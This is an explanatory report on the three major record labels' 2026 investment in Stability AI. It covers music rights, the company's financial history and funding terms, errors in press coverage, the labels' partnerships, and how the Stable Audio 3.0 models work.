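# Sony, Warner and Universal's investment in Stability AI

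## Who are Stability AI and the three major record companies?

Stability AI is a Los Angeles company that makes generative AI models. It became famous for the image generator Stable Diffusion and now sells tools to professionals in music, games and film. Universal Music Group, Sony Music Group and Warner Music Group are the world's three largest record companies, known as the majors. On 25 August 2026, Stability AI (2026) announced that all three had bought shares in the company as part of a $76 million funding round with at least eleven named investors. Nobody has disclosed how much of that sum came from the majors.

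Record companies earn money from rights in music. AI music companies sell software that generates new music on request, and to build it they have to process a great deal of music made by other people. Most of this story depends on who holds the rights to that earlier music and what they have agreed to.

### What the majors own

Every recorded song has two copyrights. One covers the recording of a particular performance, which the industry calls the master. The other covers the composition, which is the music and the words. If ten singers record the same song, there are ten masters and one composition, and eleven different companies could own them.

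The majors hold rights to both recordings and compositions, through separate divisions. Warner Music Group's recorded-music business, which includes Atlantic Records, Warner Records and Parlophone, had revenue of $5.408 billion in the year to September 2025, or 81% of the group's total, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. Its publishing arm, Warner Chappell Music, had revenue of $1.306 billion. A music publisher licenses compositions and shares the proceeds with the songwriters. Warner Chappell has more than two million compositions.

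The major record companies don't own all the music in their catalogues outright. Warner's contracts with new artists usually give the label either the copyright in the recordings for its full term or a long exclusive licence. Established artists more often grant only the licence. Some songwriters transfer all or part of their copyright to Warner Chappell, while others keep it and let the company administer their songs for a number of years. US law also allows authors or their estates to end a copyright transfer after a set period. Whether a label may license a given recording to an AI company therefore depends on the contract for that recording, and contracts for older music were probably written without AI in mind.

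The majors' share of the market is very large, but the usual figures differ in what they cover. Radio X reported full-year shares for 2025 that count only "current" music, meaning recent releases, and a mid-year tally that also includes older music. Both appear to cover only the United States. For publishing, Luminate's *BMG+Concord Deal Would Underscore the Power of Music Publishing* (2026) gives worldwide estimates by Goldman Sachs.

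| | Recent releases, 2025 | All recordings, mid-2025 | Publishing worldwide, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 37.48% | 38.56% | 23% |
| Sony | 25.92% | 27.69% | 24% |
| Warner | 16.43% | 18.71% | 12% |
| Together | 79.83% | 84.96% | 59% |

The majors are dominant in North America and Europe but "little more than bit-part players" elsewhere, according to MIDiA Research's *Music Market Shares*, which puts worldwide recorded-music revenue at $39.5 billion in 2025. Universal, the biggest of the three, earned $10.5 billion of the $36.2 billion world total in 2024, according to MIDiA Research's *Global Recorded Music Revenues Reach $36.2 Billion in 2024 Amid Slower Growth*. That is about 29%, well below its American share.

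Market share also overstates how much music the majors could license on their own authority, because it includes records they distribute for others but do not own. Radio X attributed much of one label's gain in 2025 to its distribution service.

### Why a music generator needs recordings

A music generator is a neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable internal values. Before training, these values are arbitrary and the program can produce only noise. Training adjusts them using real examples. In one common design, called diffusion, the software compresses a clip of real music into a compact set of numbers and adds random noise, and the network estimates which part is noise. The software then adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error. After an enormous number of rounds, the network can start from pure noise and remove it step by step until something that sounds like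 music remains. Text labels on the training clips, such as "slow piano blues", let users ask for a style in words.

Such a program could learn about chords and melody from sheet music, but not how a snare drum sounds in a small room or what a singer does at the end of a long note. For that, the developer needs a large amount of accurately labelled audio in many styles. The majors have decades of recordings. A developer can also license stock-music libraries, use recordings whose makers allow free reuse, or pay musicians to record new material, but none of these sources will supply the hits.

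Training an AI model on a commercial recording involves copying both the master and the composition. A developer who does not want to rely on a legal exception such as fair use (the US defence that allows some unlicensed copying) therefore needs permission from the label and the publisher or publishers, which are often different companies. Warner Music Group tells its shareholders that licensing catalogues to train "ethical AI models" could bring in significant value, but it also warns that a flood of AI-generated material could devalue music made by people.

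### Training licences, output rights and equity

Sony, Warner and Universal invested in Stability AI as part of a group that put in $76 million and included a games publisher and several investment firms. Buying shares in a company does not license anything to it, but news reports about labels and AI companies tend to confuse different kinds of arrangement. *Stability AI se relance dans la musique avec Sean Parker aux manettes* (2026), a French news report of 4 October, attributes the full $76 million to the big labels and, in the same sentence, describes them as granting Stability AI catalogue licences.

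A *training licence* is permission to use recordings or songs to train a model. Klay Vision, another Los Angeles company, was the first AI company to sign licensing deals with all three majors, according to *Record Labels Back AI-Music Startup*, and those deals let it train on music they control. A training licence does not by itself determine what customers may do with the music the model generates.

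*Output rights* are the terms on which a user may download, sell or stream an AI-generated track. An AI company could hold a training licence for every recording it used and still run what the trade calls a walled garden, a service in which people can make and hear AI music but cannot take it elsewhere. Output rights may matter as much to a label as the training licence, because a track that stays inside the service cannot appear on Spotify and compete with the label's own releases.

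*Equity* means shares. A shareholder owns part of the company and gains if its value rises. The company gets money, but it gets the right to use the shareholder's music only if a separate agreement grants it. Warner Music Group distinguishes the two, saying that it has commercial arrangements with digital music services and "in addition" invests in some of them, including the French streaming service Deezer. Similarly, Sony bought shares in Stability AI even though the company's announcement of the investment named Universal and Warner, but not Sony, as existing strategic partners.

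### Stability AI's rise and near-collapse

Stability AI began in London in 2019, according to Tech.eu's *Stability AI raises $76M, with Warner and Sony investing*. Its founder was Emad Mostaque, a former hedge-fund manager. The company was little known until August 2022, when it released Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a typed description into a picture. Much of the science came from outside the company. National Technology News' *UK generative AI firm Stability AI 'raises $80m' in funding* credits the model's development to Ludwig Maximilian University in Germany and the start-up Runway. Unlike rivals such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion had model files that anyone could download and run, an arrangement now usually called open weights.

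*Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI's 'complicated' founder* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024) gives the fullest account of Stability AI's 2022 funding round, based on interviews with 20 investors, former employees and others close to the company and on hundreds of pages of its documents. Weeks before the deal, smaller backers had valued the company at $100 million, and it was behind on its bills to Amazon's cloud service. About ten days after the model's first release, the New York hedge fund Coatue sent Mostaque an introductory email, and ten days later he was telling people he had an offer. Coatue agreed to invest $50 million at a valuation of $500 million. The venture firm Lightspeed then joined, and by the time the deal closed on 19 September, the round had grown to $101 million and the valuation to $1 billion. The company announced the round on 17 October 2022, according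 to WSGR, the law firm that advised it.

Stability AI's popularity did not bring in much money. The company gave its models away and experimented with ways to earn revenue around them, while its computing costs climbed. It had no backer comparable to OpenAI's Microsoft. In 2023 it sought new investment, reportedly at a valuation of about $4 billion, but did not raise a large round (Mostaque disputes that there were formal talks about valuation). Lightspeed complained that the company's latest cash figures did not match what it had heard earlier. On 24 October 2023 Coatue demanded that Mostaque step down and that the company explore a sale. Mostaque, who controlled a majority of the votes, stayed.

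Senior people kept leaving Stability AI. Ed Newton-Rex, who ran its work on audio models, left in 2023 because he objected to the company's approach to copyright, almost three years before the major record companies invested. He told Mathews and Garfinkle that he and the company disagreed about what kind of data a developer should train on, an argument that now surrounds AI music.

Mostaque resigned in March 2024. *Stability AI's Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* (Metz and Bergen, 2024) describes the quarrels with investors and waves of senior departures that preceded his resignation. Two executives took over as interim co-CEOs. The Decoder's *Stability AI gets new CEO and funding* cites figures from The Information on the company's finances. In the first quarter of 2024, it reportedly took in less than $5 million and lost more than $30 million, and it owed nearly $100 million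 to cloud providers.

### The June 2024 rescue

On 25 June 2024 Stability AI (2024) announced a new group of investors, a new chief executive, Prem Akkaraju, and a new executive chairman, Sean Parker. It gave no figures. The Wall Street Journal reported the terms, and SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI appoints new CEO and closes funding round reportedly worth $80M* (2024) summarises them:

- about $80 million of new money from the investors;
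- more than $100 million of existing debt, which suppliers agreed to forgive;
- release from about $300 million of future spending obligations, mostly to cloud providers.

The investors' cash was the smallest of these sums. The three total $480 million, but that figure overstates the rescue, because the company also gave up the computing it no longer had to buy. Without the suppliers' concessions, repaying the debt would have used up all the new money. The company has not published these terms, but the size of the debt fits the earlier report of what it owed to cloud providers. In December 2024, Akkaraju also said publicly that the company had "a clean balance sheet, no debt, nothing".

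Hays (2024) reports that remark in *Stability AI's new CEO, hired six months ago, says business growing*. Akkaraju said the creditors agreed because they saw that Stability AI's technology was too important to fail. A simpler explanation is that a bankrupt customer pays its suppliers very little. Akkaraju also claimed "triple digit growth" but declined to say what revenue was growing from, so the claim is hard to assess.

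The rescue changed who ran the company as well as what it owed. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Sean Parker and Prem Akkaraju Represented by MTO Corporate Team* (2024), a notice from the two men's lawyers, refers to "new leadership and control". Coatue and Lightspeed, which had fallen out with Mostaque, invested again, and Coatue regained a board seat. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested.

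Parker has been on both sides of the music industry's last major fight over technology. He co-founded Napster, a file-sharing service that let people swap songs without paying until the record companies' lawsuits shut it down in 2001. The Information's *Sean Parker Spreads the Gospel of AI Music* reports that he has called himself an "outlaw renegade" of that period. He later served as president of Facebook, then became an early investor in Spotify, the licensed streaming service, through the venture firm Founders Fund.

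Akkaraju had been chief executive of Weta Digital, the visual-effects studio that worked on James Cameron's *Avatar* films, and had worked with Parker there. While negotiating with Stability AI's creditors, he called Cameron to ask whether the company was worth the trouble. Cameron later joined its board.

Stability AI's location and customers changed with its management. In June 2024 the Associated Press still called it "London-based" in *AI image-generator startup Stability AI looks for reshoot with new CEO*, published by ABC News, but the company datelined its own announcement Los Angeles and has since closed its London office. Parker promised to keep releasing open models and listed the businesses that were supposed to pay for them: services for developers, custom models for large companies, consumer applications, and production tools for everyone from independent creators to major studios.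 By August 2026 the company emphasized the last of these, describing itself as a maker of "purpose-built AI products for professional creatives across music, gaming, and entertainment". Film studios and record companies have lawyers who will ask where a model's training data came from, which hobbyists seldom did, and they usually have catalogues of their own to protect.

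## Who put up the $76 million, and on what terms?

Stability AI announced on 25 August 2026 that it had raised $76 million in "new capital" in a Series B round. Venture investors label a company's successive share sales with letters, so a Series B is in theory the second large one, but Stability AI had already raised $101 million in 2022 and about $80 million in 2024. The 2026 round is the smallest of the three.

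### The investors and the board

Stability AI named eleven investors in the round. Six were new shareholders: the three majors, the games publisher Electronic Arts, AMD Ventures (the chipmaker's investment arm) and the investment firm Pacific Alliance Ventures. The other five were existing shareholders who had also invested in the 2024 rescue: the hedge fund Coatue, the venture firm Greycroft, Kadmos Capital, Sean Parker and Eric Schmidt.

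The announcement lists Universal, Warner and Electronic Arts both as new investors and as "existing strategic partners", since the three had agreed to develop tools with Stability AI before they bought any of its shares. Electronic Arts was an unusual buyer at the time because a buyout had just left it with substantial debt. A Saudi-led consortium had taken the publisher private three weeks earlier in the largest leveraged buyout ever, according to The Next Web's *Stability AI raises $76mn from Universal, Warner, Sony Music and EA*.

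The announcement also lists earlier investors, including Lightspeed, Mantis Capital, Sound Ventures, the advertising group WPP, James Cameron, the former Disney executive Kevin Mayer, the television producer Mark Burnett and Akkaraju himself. Stability AI did not say that any of them put money into the Series B, and several reporters later mixed up the two groups. A co-founder sued in 2023, alleging that he was duped into selling his stake for $100, and that dispute was still open in late August, according to 中财网's *Stability AI获音乐巨头7600万融资背书* (2026), a short Chinese market-news item.

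Stability AI said it will use the money to develop its products for creative production, do more applied research, and expand its professional services arm, which works directly for clients. The company did not say how much would go to each. The Next Web and Music Business Worldwide's *Universal, Sony, Warner join $76M funding round in Stability AI* both quote a line from "the release", to the effect that artist-centred AI will win only if licensed platforms are better to use than unlicensed ones. Neither the version on the company's website nor the press-wire copy contains that line, so it may come from a different company statement.

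With the round, Stability AI also announced a new director, Thomas Laffont, who co-founded Coatue. The board now has five members:

| Director | Role | Link to the investors |
|---|---|---|
| Sean Parker | Executive chairman | Invested in this round himself |
| Thomas Laffont | Co-founder of Coatue | Coatue invested in this round |
| Dana Settle | Co-founder of Greycroft | Greycroft invested in this round |
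| James Cameron | Film director | Earlier investor |
| Prem Akkaraju | Chief executive | Earlier investor |

No label executive sits on the board, and neither does anyone from Electronic Arts. Parker and the co-founders of two firms that have backed the company twice since 2024 hold three of the five votes. The majors' investment did not come with a publicly announced board seat.

Almost everything known about the round comes from Stability AI itself. *MoFo Advises Stability AI on $76 Million Series B Funding Round*, a notice from the company's lawyers, Morrison Foerster, confirms the sum and the six new investors but includes nothing about price or shareholders' rights.

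### What later reports got wrong

The most common error is to attribute the whole $76 million to the three labels. It appeared within a day in Nehrkorn (2026), *Stability AI holt 76 Millionen Dollar von Universal, Sony und Warner* ("Stability AI gets 76 million dollars from Universal, Sony and Warner"). Three days later, 송 (2026) made the same error in the headline *소니·유니버설·워너뮤직, 경쟁사엔 소송 걸고 스태빌리티AI엔 1050억원 투자했다*, which describes the three labels as suing Stability AI's competitors and investing 105 billion won, the equivalent of the full sum, in Stability AI. The article itself correctly lists the other investors. The Next Web's headline adds Electronic Arts to the three labels but leaves out seven of the eleven investors.

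Stability AI named eight investors besides the labels. SiliconANGLE's *Major record labels, AMD back $76M round for Stability AI* (2026) correctly reported on the day of the announcement that "more than a half-dozen others" had joined them.

Other reporters said the labels led the round. Kitson (2026), in *Sony, Universal and Warner invest in Stability AI*, wrote on 4 September that the three were "leading" it. In venture finance, the lead investor usually negotiates the price and main terms, often puts in the largest amount, and frequently takes a board seat. Stability AI named no lead investor, and the one board appointment it announced went to Coatue. Kitson also wrote that WPP invested in this round, and Interspace Music's *Stability AI Secures $76 Million Series B With All Three Majors* lists Cameron as an investor in it. The announcement lists WPP and Cameron only as earlier backers.

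Some coverage also wrongly treated the share purchase as a licence. 中财网 described the investors as core partners in content licensing, joint development and distribution, and 24matins reported in October that the deal included catalogue licences. There is no such licence in the announcement. Universal and Warner already had partnerships with Stability AI under separate terms.

The same French article could make the August fundraising look like October news. Its opening summary says that Stability AI "now" relies on the big labels and their $76 million, but gives no date. The end-of-August date appears only further down. The article then says that Stability AI has "since" launched three new audio models. If it means the three open models in the Stable Audio 3.0 family, the order is wrong, because those came out in May. The $76 million in the October coverage is the money raised in August,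 and that coverage describes no further round.

### Was Stability AI the first?

Paine writes in the trade magazine Music Week (*Stability AI secures $76m in new funding with all three majors*) that Stability AI is "believed to be" the first AI company to get direct equity investment from all three majors in one funding round, but doesn't say who believes it. Stability AI didn't make the claim in its announcement, although it had good reason to if it was sure. Interspace Music repeated the claim as fact.

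Klay Vision is Stability AI's obvious rival for the first such deal, but "Back" in the title *Record Labels Back AI-Music Startup* appears to mean that the majors granted Klay licences, not that they bought shares. Klay could therefore have been the first to get licences, and Stability AI the first to get equity investment.

Paine's wording is also narrow. It excludes an AI company that gained the three labels as shareholders over several rounds, or one in which a label invested through a fund. Private companies generally do not have to publish full shareholder lists, so there could be an earlier case that the trade press does not know about. The claim is plausible and nothing in the coverage of the round contradicts it, but it should keep the qualifier "believed to be".

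### The $232 million raised since June 2024

Stability AI says it has raised $232 million under Akkaraju, including the new $76 million round. By that figure, it raised $156 million between his appointment in June 2024 and the Series B. The company describes the total as "two equity rounds and convertible notes". Convertible notes are loans that can later turn into shares.

The two equity rounds are almost certainly the 2024 rescue and the Series B, since Stability AI said that Coatue and the other returning investors were taking part in "a second consecutive round under new leadership". The 2024 round brought in about $80 million, a figure that Reuters' *Cash-strapped Stability AI raises $80 million with new CEO and board* (2024) attributes to a person familiar with the matter. The notes would then account for the remainder:

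$156 million − $80 million = about $76 million

The estimate matches the size of the Series B by coincidence. It is rough, because it depends on a figure from an anonymous source and assumes that all of the 2024 money bought shares. Still, it suggests that Stability AI borrowed a good deal between the two rounds, from lenders it has not identified.

Notes commonly turn into shares when a company next sells stock, often at a discount. A hypothetical lender of $10 million whose note carried a 20% discount would receive shares that cost the new investors $12.5 million. Stability AI has not said whether its notes carried a discount, whether they converted in August, or whether any are still outstanding. If any have yet to convert, the labels' percentages could shrink when they do.

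송 points out that the $232 million excludes whatever Stability AI raised before Akkaraju arrived, although The Next Web's introduction and 中财网 both call it the company's "total funding". Adding the $101 million round of 2022 brings the total to at least $333 million.

### What the investors have not disclosed

Nobody can work out the majors' stakes from the announcement. The percentage of a company that an investor buys depends on two numbers, and Stability AI published neither of them:

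stake = amount invested ÷ post-money valuation

The post-money valuation is what the parties agree the company is worth, including the new money. If a label had put in $20 million, it would own 4% of Stability AI at a post-money valuation of $500 million, or 2% at $1 billion. The valuations in the table are invented, and so are the first two amounts, but the $76 million is real.

| Amount invested | Stake at $500 million | Stake at $1 billion |
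|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 1% | 0.5% |
| $20 million | 4% | 2% |
| $76 million (the entire round) | 15.2% | 7.6% |

There is no reason to think the eleven named investors split the round equally, since a hedge fund, a games publisher and an individual such as Schmidt rarely invest the same amount. If they had, each would have put in about $6.9 million, and the three majors about $21 million together.

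Sony, Warner and Universal together paid less than $76 million, because at least eight other investors contributed to the round. Even the full $76 million would buy half of Stability AI only if its post-money valuation were $152 million, which is less than the company had raised under Akkaraju before the round. A valuation that low is possible for a company that nearly collapsed, but the three labels very probably bought a minority stake, and perhaps a small one. Press reports that attribute the full sum to them would overstate their stake at any given valuation.

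Some companies disclose more. Suno, an AI music generator that the majors' trade association sued in 2024, raised $400 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $5.4 billion, 송 reports. If that valuation includes the new money, the investors in that round together bought about 7.4% of Suno. The same calculation isn't possible for Stability AI without a current valuation. Its $1 billion valuation from 2022 predates the crisis, and it sought a $4 billion valuation in 2023 but didn't get it.

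The value of the labels' shares depends on their class as well as the percentage of the company they represent. Venture investors usually receive preferred shares, which often entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything from a sale. If somebody bought Stability AI for $200 million, the imaginary label that paid $20 million for 4% would get $8 million from ordinary shares, assuming no one else had to be paid first. With preferred shares, it could recover its full $20 million, provided the sale raised enough to pay everyone with an equal or better claim. Stability AI has not said which class the majors hold, or whether all eleven investors received the same one.

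The labels are not on the board, but they could still have a say in other ways. A shareholder can negotiate the right to send an observer, who attends board meetings and reads the papers but cannot vote. It can also negotiate a veto over particular decisions, such as selling the company or issuing a new class of shares. A label with 2% and a veto over a sale would have more power than one with 4% and no special rights. Stability AI has not said whether the labels have any of these rights.

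It is also unclear whether every label paid entirely in cash. A company can issue shares in exchange for something other than money, and a record company would naturally offer a licence. The phrase "new capital" suggests cash. Akkaraju said that the investors provide "not only capital, but expertise, credibility, and direct connection to artists", without mentioning recordings or songs. If a label received some of its shares for a licence, the amount in the stake formula would include the value the two sides put on that licence, and Stability AI would have less to spend than the headline figure.

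The majors' own accounts could contain an answer, but they are so large that a purchase of shares in Stability AI could go through them without being named or priced. Warner had revenue of $7.437 billion in the year to 30 September 2026, according to *YouTube paid Warner Music about $1bn in fiscal 2026* (Boles, 2026). The hypothetical $20 million investment would equal less than 0.3% of that, and the entire Series B about 1%. Companies commonly combine holdings of this size with others in a single line. Warner doesn't publish a dollar figure even for YouTube, one of its biggest customers. It reports that YouTube supplied 14% of its revenue, and Music Business Worldwide used that percentage to calculate the estimate of about $1.04 billion that Boles gives.

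## What have the labels agreed to build or license with Stability AI?

Universal and Warner agreed in late 2025 to develop music-making tools with Stability AI, nine to ten months before announcing that they had bought shares in it. Neither has publicly licensed its catalogue to the company for training. Sony has announced no partnership with Stability AI. Several reports nevertheless describe the labels as having licensed their catalogues to it.

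### Universal's alliance

Universal and Stability AI (2025) announced a "strategic alliance" in a joint statement on 30 October 2025. They mostly promised research. Stability AI's research and product teams would work with Universal and its artists to find out what musicians need, explore new ideas for recording and composing, and study how artists take up AI tools. The artists' feedback would then guide the design of professional tools for artists, producers and songwriters.

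Universal could contribute feedback to work of this kind without supplying any music. For example, if a producer tried a prototype and complained that the drums drifted out of time after a minute, Stability AI could fix the fault using recordings it already has permission to use.

The phrase "fully licensed, commercially safe AI music tools" sounds most like a licence in the statement, but those tools did not exist yet, and the companies did not say whose music they would need or who would license it. The music could come from Universal or from a stock-music library. In the same statement, Stability AI described its existing Stable Audio models as "trained exclusively on licensed data", so by its own account it could meet that standard before the alliance began.

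Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, said the company would consider only products based on models that are "trained responsibly". He did not define the term. It could mean that the rights holders had licensed every recording, or it could also require each artist's consent.

On 29 October, the day before the Stability AI announcement, Universal settled its copyright lawsuit against Udio, an AI music generator, and licensed recordings and compositions for Udio's new subscription service. *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*, a commentary by the law firm Manatt, covers both deals. Universal expected the Udio licences to earn money for its artists and songwriters. The Stability AI statement has no equivalent terms. Universal also had no lawsuit against Stability AI, so there were no claims over past copying to settle.

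Manatt's lawyers listed questions that artists should ask about such deals, including whether anyone will ask for their consent before a developer trains on their work, when they will be paid, whether they can audit the figures, and whether the label will count AI income towards recouping their advance, the money it paid them up front. Universal and Stability AI answered none of these in their statement. Several of the questions matter only if Universal's music goes into a model, and the companies have not said that it will.

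### Warner's partnership

Warner and Stability AI (2025) announced a collaboration on 19 November 2025. They said they would develop "professional-grade tools" for artists, songwriters and producers to experiment, compose and produce with, "using ethically trained models". They also said they would work directly with artists to learn how they use new technology. The statement is less specific about research than Universal's. Like Nash with "responsibly", the companies did not clearly define "ethically".

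Warner and Stability AI said the project would open "new pathways for revenue". That could mean that Stability AI would pay Warner for music, or only that artists would earn more from records they made with the tools. Carletta Higginson, Warner's chief digital officer, said the two companies were "laying the groundwork" for an ethical music ecosystem, which suggests the project was at an early stage.

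Warner, too, announced a more specific deal with Udio on the same day. The companies said that Udio's planned platform would use models "trained on licensed and authorized music" and that the agreement covered Warner's recordings and music publishing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025). Warner gave no such description of what its Stability AI partnership covered.

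| | Universal and Stability AI | Warner and Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Planned work | Joint research and professional tools | Professional tools |
| Artists' part | Feedback and research into their needs | Direct work with both companies |
| Description of the models | "responsibly trained" | "ethically trained" |
| Training licence | None stated | None stated |
| Catalogue | None named | None named |
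| Payment | No terms | "new pathways for revenue", no terms |
| Artists' right to opt in or out | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

None of this rules out a private licence. The two labels might not have bothered to announce a small research licence covering recordings by a few willing artists. But both publicised their Udio deals within the same three weeks, so they had little obvious reason to keep quiet about a large catalogue licence to Stability AI.

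### Sony and Electronic Arts

Sony had no comparable announced partnership when it invested, as The Next Web pointed out. *Stability AI Closed a $76 Million Series B* (2026), on the hedge-fund site HedgeCo.Net, attributes the same observation to TechCrunch. In the press-wire version of the August announcement, Stability AI names Electronic Arts, Universal, Warner and WPP, "and others", as companies that chose it as a strategic partner, but mentions Sony only as an investor. Stability AI would hardly leave one of the world's largest record companies off a list meant to impress customers, although "and others" could include Sony. Sony does not appear to have announced a partnership since, so its shares are its only publicly known tie to Stability AI.

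Electronic Arts, a games publisher, partnered with Stability AI a week before Universal did. The two companies planned to develop models, tools and workflows for the publisher's own artists, designers and developers. Electronic Arts hopes that Stability AI's image generators will speed up its designers' work, according to SiliconANGLE. The Next Web reported that the deal involved building models on the publisher's catalogue and intellectual property. That would be simpler for Electronic Arts than for a record company, because a games publisher usually owns the artwork its employees make, while a label has to check what each artist's contract allows.

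### Did the labels license their catalogues?

Claims of a catalogue licence predate the funding round. The earliest appears to be the headline of *Copyright’s witching hour strikes as Universal Music Group announce licensing agreements*, a post about copyright law that calls Universal's deals with Udio and Stability AI "licensing agreements". That term fits the Udio deal, and the two deals were easy to confuse because Universal announced them a day apart.

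The day after Warner's announcement, Wieduwilt (2025) similarly wrote in *Warner Music Group partners with Stability AI* that the deal "trains AI exclusively on licensed tracks" and ensures that artists keep control and compensation. Warner and Stability AI had promised artists no specific compensation. The claim about licensed tracks probably comes from a sentence about Stable Audio that appears word for word in both the Warner and Universal statements. That sentence is Stability AI's standard description of models it had already built, and it doesn't describe what Warner would supply.

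By August 2026, Interspace Music had made a more specific claim, reporting that Stability AI signed "licensing agreements" with Universal, Warner and Electronic Arts about a year earlier to build new models using each company's catalogue and intellectual property. The Next Web used nearly the same words, but only about Electronic Arts, and described Universal's alliance as an agreement to co-develop tools. The similar wording suggests a common source, possibly Variety, which The Next Web credits with first reporting the funding round, but neither outlet says where the description came from.

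In October, 24matins went further still, claiming that the funding deal included catalogue licences, which would cover Sony as well. The article names no source and quotes no one. It may be based on The Information's profile of Sean Parker, since both cover some of the same ground, including his return to the music business after Napster. If the licence claim came from that profile, it would deserve more weight, because The Information has obtained confidential figures about Stability AI before. That link is only a guess, however, and neither Stability AI nor the labels have publicly confirmed such a licence.

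In August, Stability AI said nothing about the labels' catalogues, though permission from all three majors to train on them would have been bigger news than the $76 million and would have supported its claim to work alongside rights holders. That week, Music Business Worldwide, which follows such deals closely, described the Universal and Warner partnerships as agreements to develop tools. A licence granted as part of the August round could not have covered the original training of Stable Audio 3.0, which came out in May.

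Nothing the companies have published supports the October claim. The claim is weakest for Sony, which had no earlier partnership that a reporter could have mistaken for a licence. It is more plausible that Universal or Warner has privately licensed some music to Stability AI, or intends to. The best evidence for this is a remark by Warner's chief executive.

### Warner expects a product for fans

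Warner CEO Robert Kyncl wrote to his staff in September 2026 to mark the launch of new models by Suno, which Warner had sued and then licensed. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters*, he predicted that income from AI music-making would grow as Warner's other partners launched "fan-engagement tiers and platforms" where people could "remix and interact with music they know and love". He named Spotify, Udio, Klay and Stability among those partners.

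To let fans remix Warner's recordings, Stability AI would normally need permission for both the master and the composition. So if Kyncl's description fits Stability AI, Warner has either licensed some music to it already or expects to. That wouldn't establish that Warner had granted a training licence, because a label could allow remixing without allowing training. Software can slow down a recording or swap its drum part without anyone having trained a model on that recording.

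That description does not fit well with what the companies have said. A month earlier, Stability AI had called itself a maker of products for "professional creatives" and was promoting a plugin for digital audio workstations, the software producers use to record and edit music. Warner's November 2025 statement was about tools for artists, songwriters and producers, and the companies did not mention a service for fans.

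Kyncl may have written loosely. He covered four very different companies in one sentence, in a letter mainly about a fifth, and his description suits Udio much better, since Udio plans to let subscribers customise, stream and share music. But Stability AI could be planning something it hasn't announced. Parker included consumer applications among Stability AI's future businesses when he took over in 2024, and Kyncl might know of such plans because Warner is both a partner and a shareholder. His letter is weak evidence that the two companies have agreed on a consumer product with Warner's music in it, since it only names Stability AI in a list, but it is a reason to watch for one.

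### No joint product so far

Stability AI and the labels do not appear to have released anything they have publicly called a joint product. In August, SiliconANGLE reported that Universal and Warner were still working with Stability AI on music production tools, and in September Kyncl referred to Stability's launch as still to come.

The Stable Audio plugin is the closest thing to the tools that the companies promised in 2025, because it lets working musicians use the models inside software they already have. But Stability AI presented it as its own product and credited no label with helping to build it. The company's home page also offers a beta of "a new way to work with Stable Audio" under Stability AI's own brand. Universal's or Warner's artists may have tested these products or influenced their design. The companies promised that sort of help in their 2025 statements, and it could easily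 go uncredited.

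## What do Stability AI's music models do, and what were they trained on?

Stability AI's current music models, the Stable Audio 3.0 family, turn a typed description into an instrumental track or a sound effect. The company released them on 20 May 2026, three months before it announced the labels' investment. It trained them on recordings from a stock-music library and a public sound archive, and its list of sources includes no catalogue from Universal, Sony or Warner.

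The models generate only instrumental music and sound effects, according to *Stable Audio 3*, the company's technical report (Evans et al., 2026). A user can ask for the backing track of a soul ballad but not for the vocals. This means the labels don't have to worry about the models imitating their stars' voices. It also means the models don't compete directly with Suno, which generates whole songs.

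### From a typed description to six minutes of sound

Digital audio is a list of numbers. A stereo recording at CD quality has 44,100 measurements a second in each of its two channels. The longest track that Stable Audio 3.0 can make is 6 minutes 20 seconds, which comes to about 33.5 million measurements. Generating that many numbers directly would be slow, so the models work on a compressed version.

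The compression comes from an autoencoder, which has two halves: an encoder that shrinks audio and a decoder that rebuilds it. The encoder cuts a recording into patches of 256 samples per channel and merges every 16 patches into one vector, a list of 256 numbers. Each vector therefore covers 256 × 16 = 4,096 samples, or a little under a tenth of a second. For the longest track:

44,100 ÷ 4,096 = about 10.77 vectors a second

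380 seconds × 10.77 = about 4,090 vectors

The company calls this 4,096-fold downsampling, which refers to the length of the sequence. The amount of data falls only 32-fold, to about a million numbers for the track, because each vector holds 256 numbers. Length matters more for speed because the network that generates the vectors compares every position in the sequence with every other.

That network is a diffusion transformer. In training, the software mixed the vectors of real recordings with random noise in varying proportions:

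mixture = (1 − *t*) × music + *t* × noise

At *t* = 0.25 the mixture is three parts music to one part noise, and at *t* = 1 it is pure noise. The network learned to estimate the difference between the noise and the music, which gives the direction from one to the other. To make a new track, the software starts with noise at *t* = 1 and follows those estimates back to *t* = 0, using the user's description and requested length. The decoder then turns the finished vectors into sound.

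Generating a track this way takes about 50 small steps. Evans and colleagues cut the number to eight with two further rounds of training. In the first, they trained the network to go from any noisy mixture straight to a finished result. A network trained like this tends to average many plausible answers, which loses fine detail. In the second, another network compared the results with real recordings that had the same description, and the training rewarded output that seemed more real than the matching recording.

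A single jump from pure noise still gives poor results, so the finished models produce eight complete drafts in turn. Between drafts, the software adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and each new draft can correct mistakes in the one before. The medium model makes a two-minute track this way in 0.78 seconds, compared with 3.87 seconds for the 50-step version, which also scored worse on automatic tests.

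Stable Audio 2.5, the previous version, always generated 190 seconds and filled any unused time with silence. The new models generate only enough vectors for the requested length, plus six seconds of padding to prevent abrupt endings. A five-second door slam takes about 120 vectors.

The same models can edit an existing recording through a technique called inpainting. The user marks one or more passages, the software blanks out the vectors for them, and the network generates new ones to fit the description and the music on either side. Replacing 15 seconds means generating about 160 vectors. The user can also blank out everything after a certain point and have the network continue the piece. Continuations drift further from the original than replaced passages do, since there is music on only one side of the gap.

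### The four models

| | Small | Small SFX | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes | Music | Sound effects | Both | Both |
| Parameters | 459 million | 459 million | 1.4 billion | 2.7 billion |
| Longest output | 2 min | 2 min | 6 min 20 s | 6 min 20 s |
| Time to make it | 0.44 s | 0.44 s | 1.31 s | 1.80 s |
| Open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Parameters are a network's adjustable values. These counts leave out the autoencoder, which adds 108 million to each small model and 852 million to the other two. The times are for an Nvidia H200, an expensive data-centre chip, but the small music model can also run on a MacBook Pro and make a two-minute track in about six seconds using only the main processor. The medium model needs about 6.5 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have.

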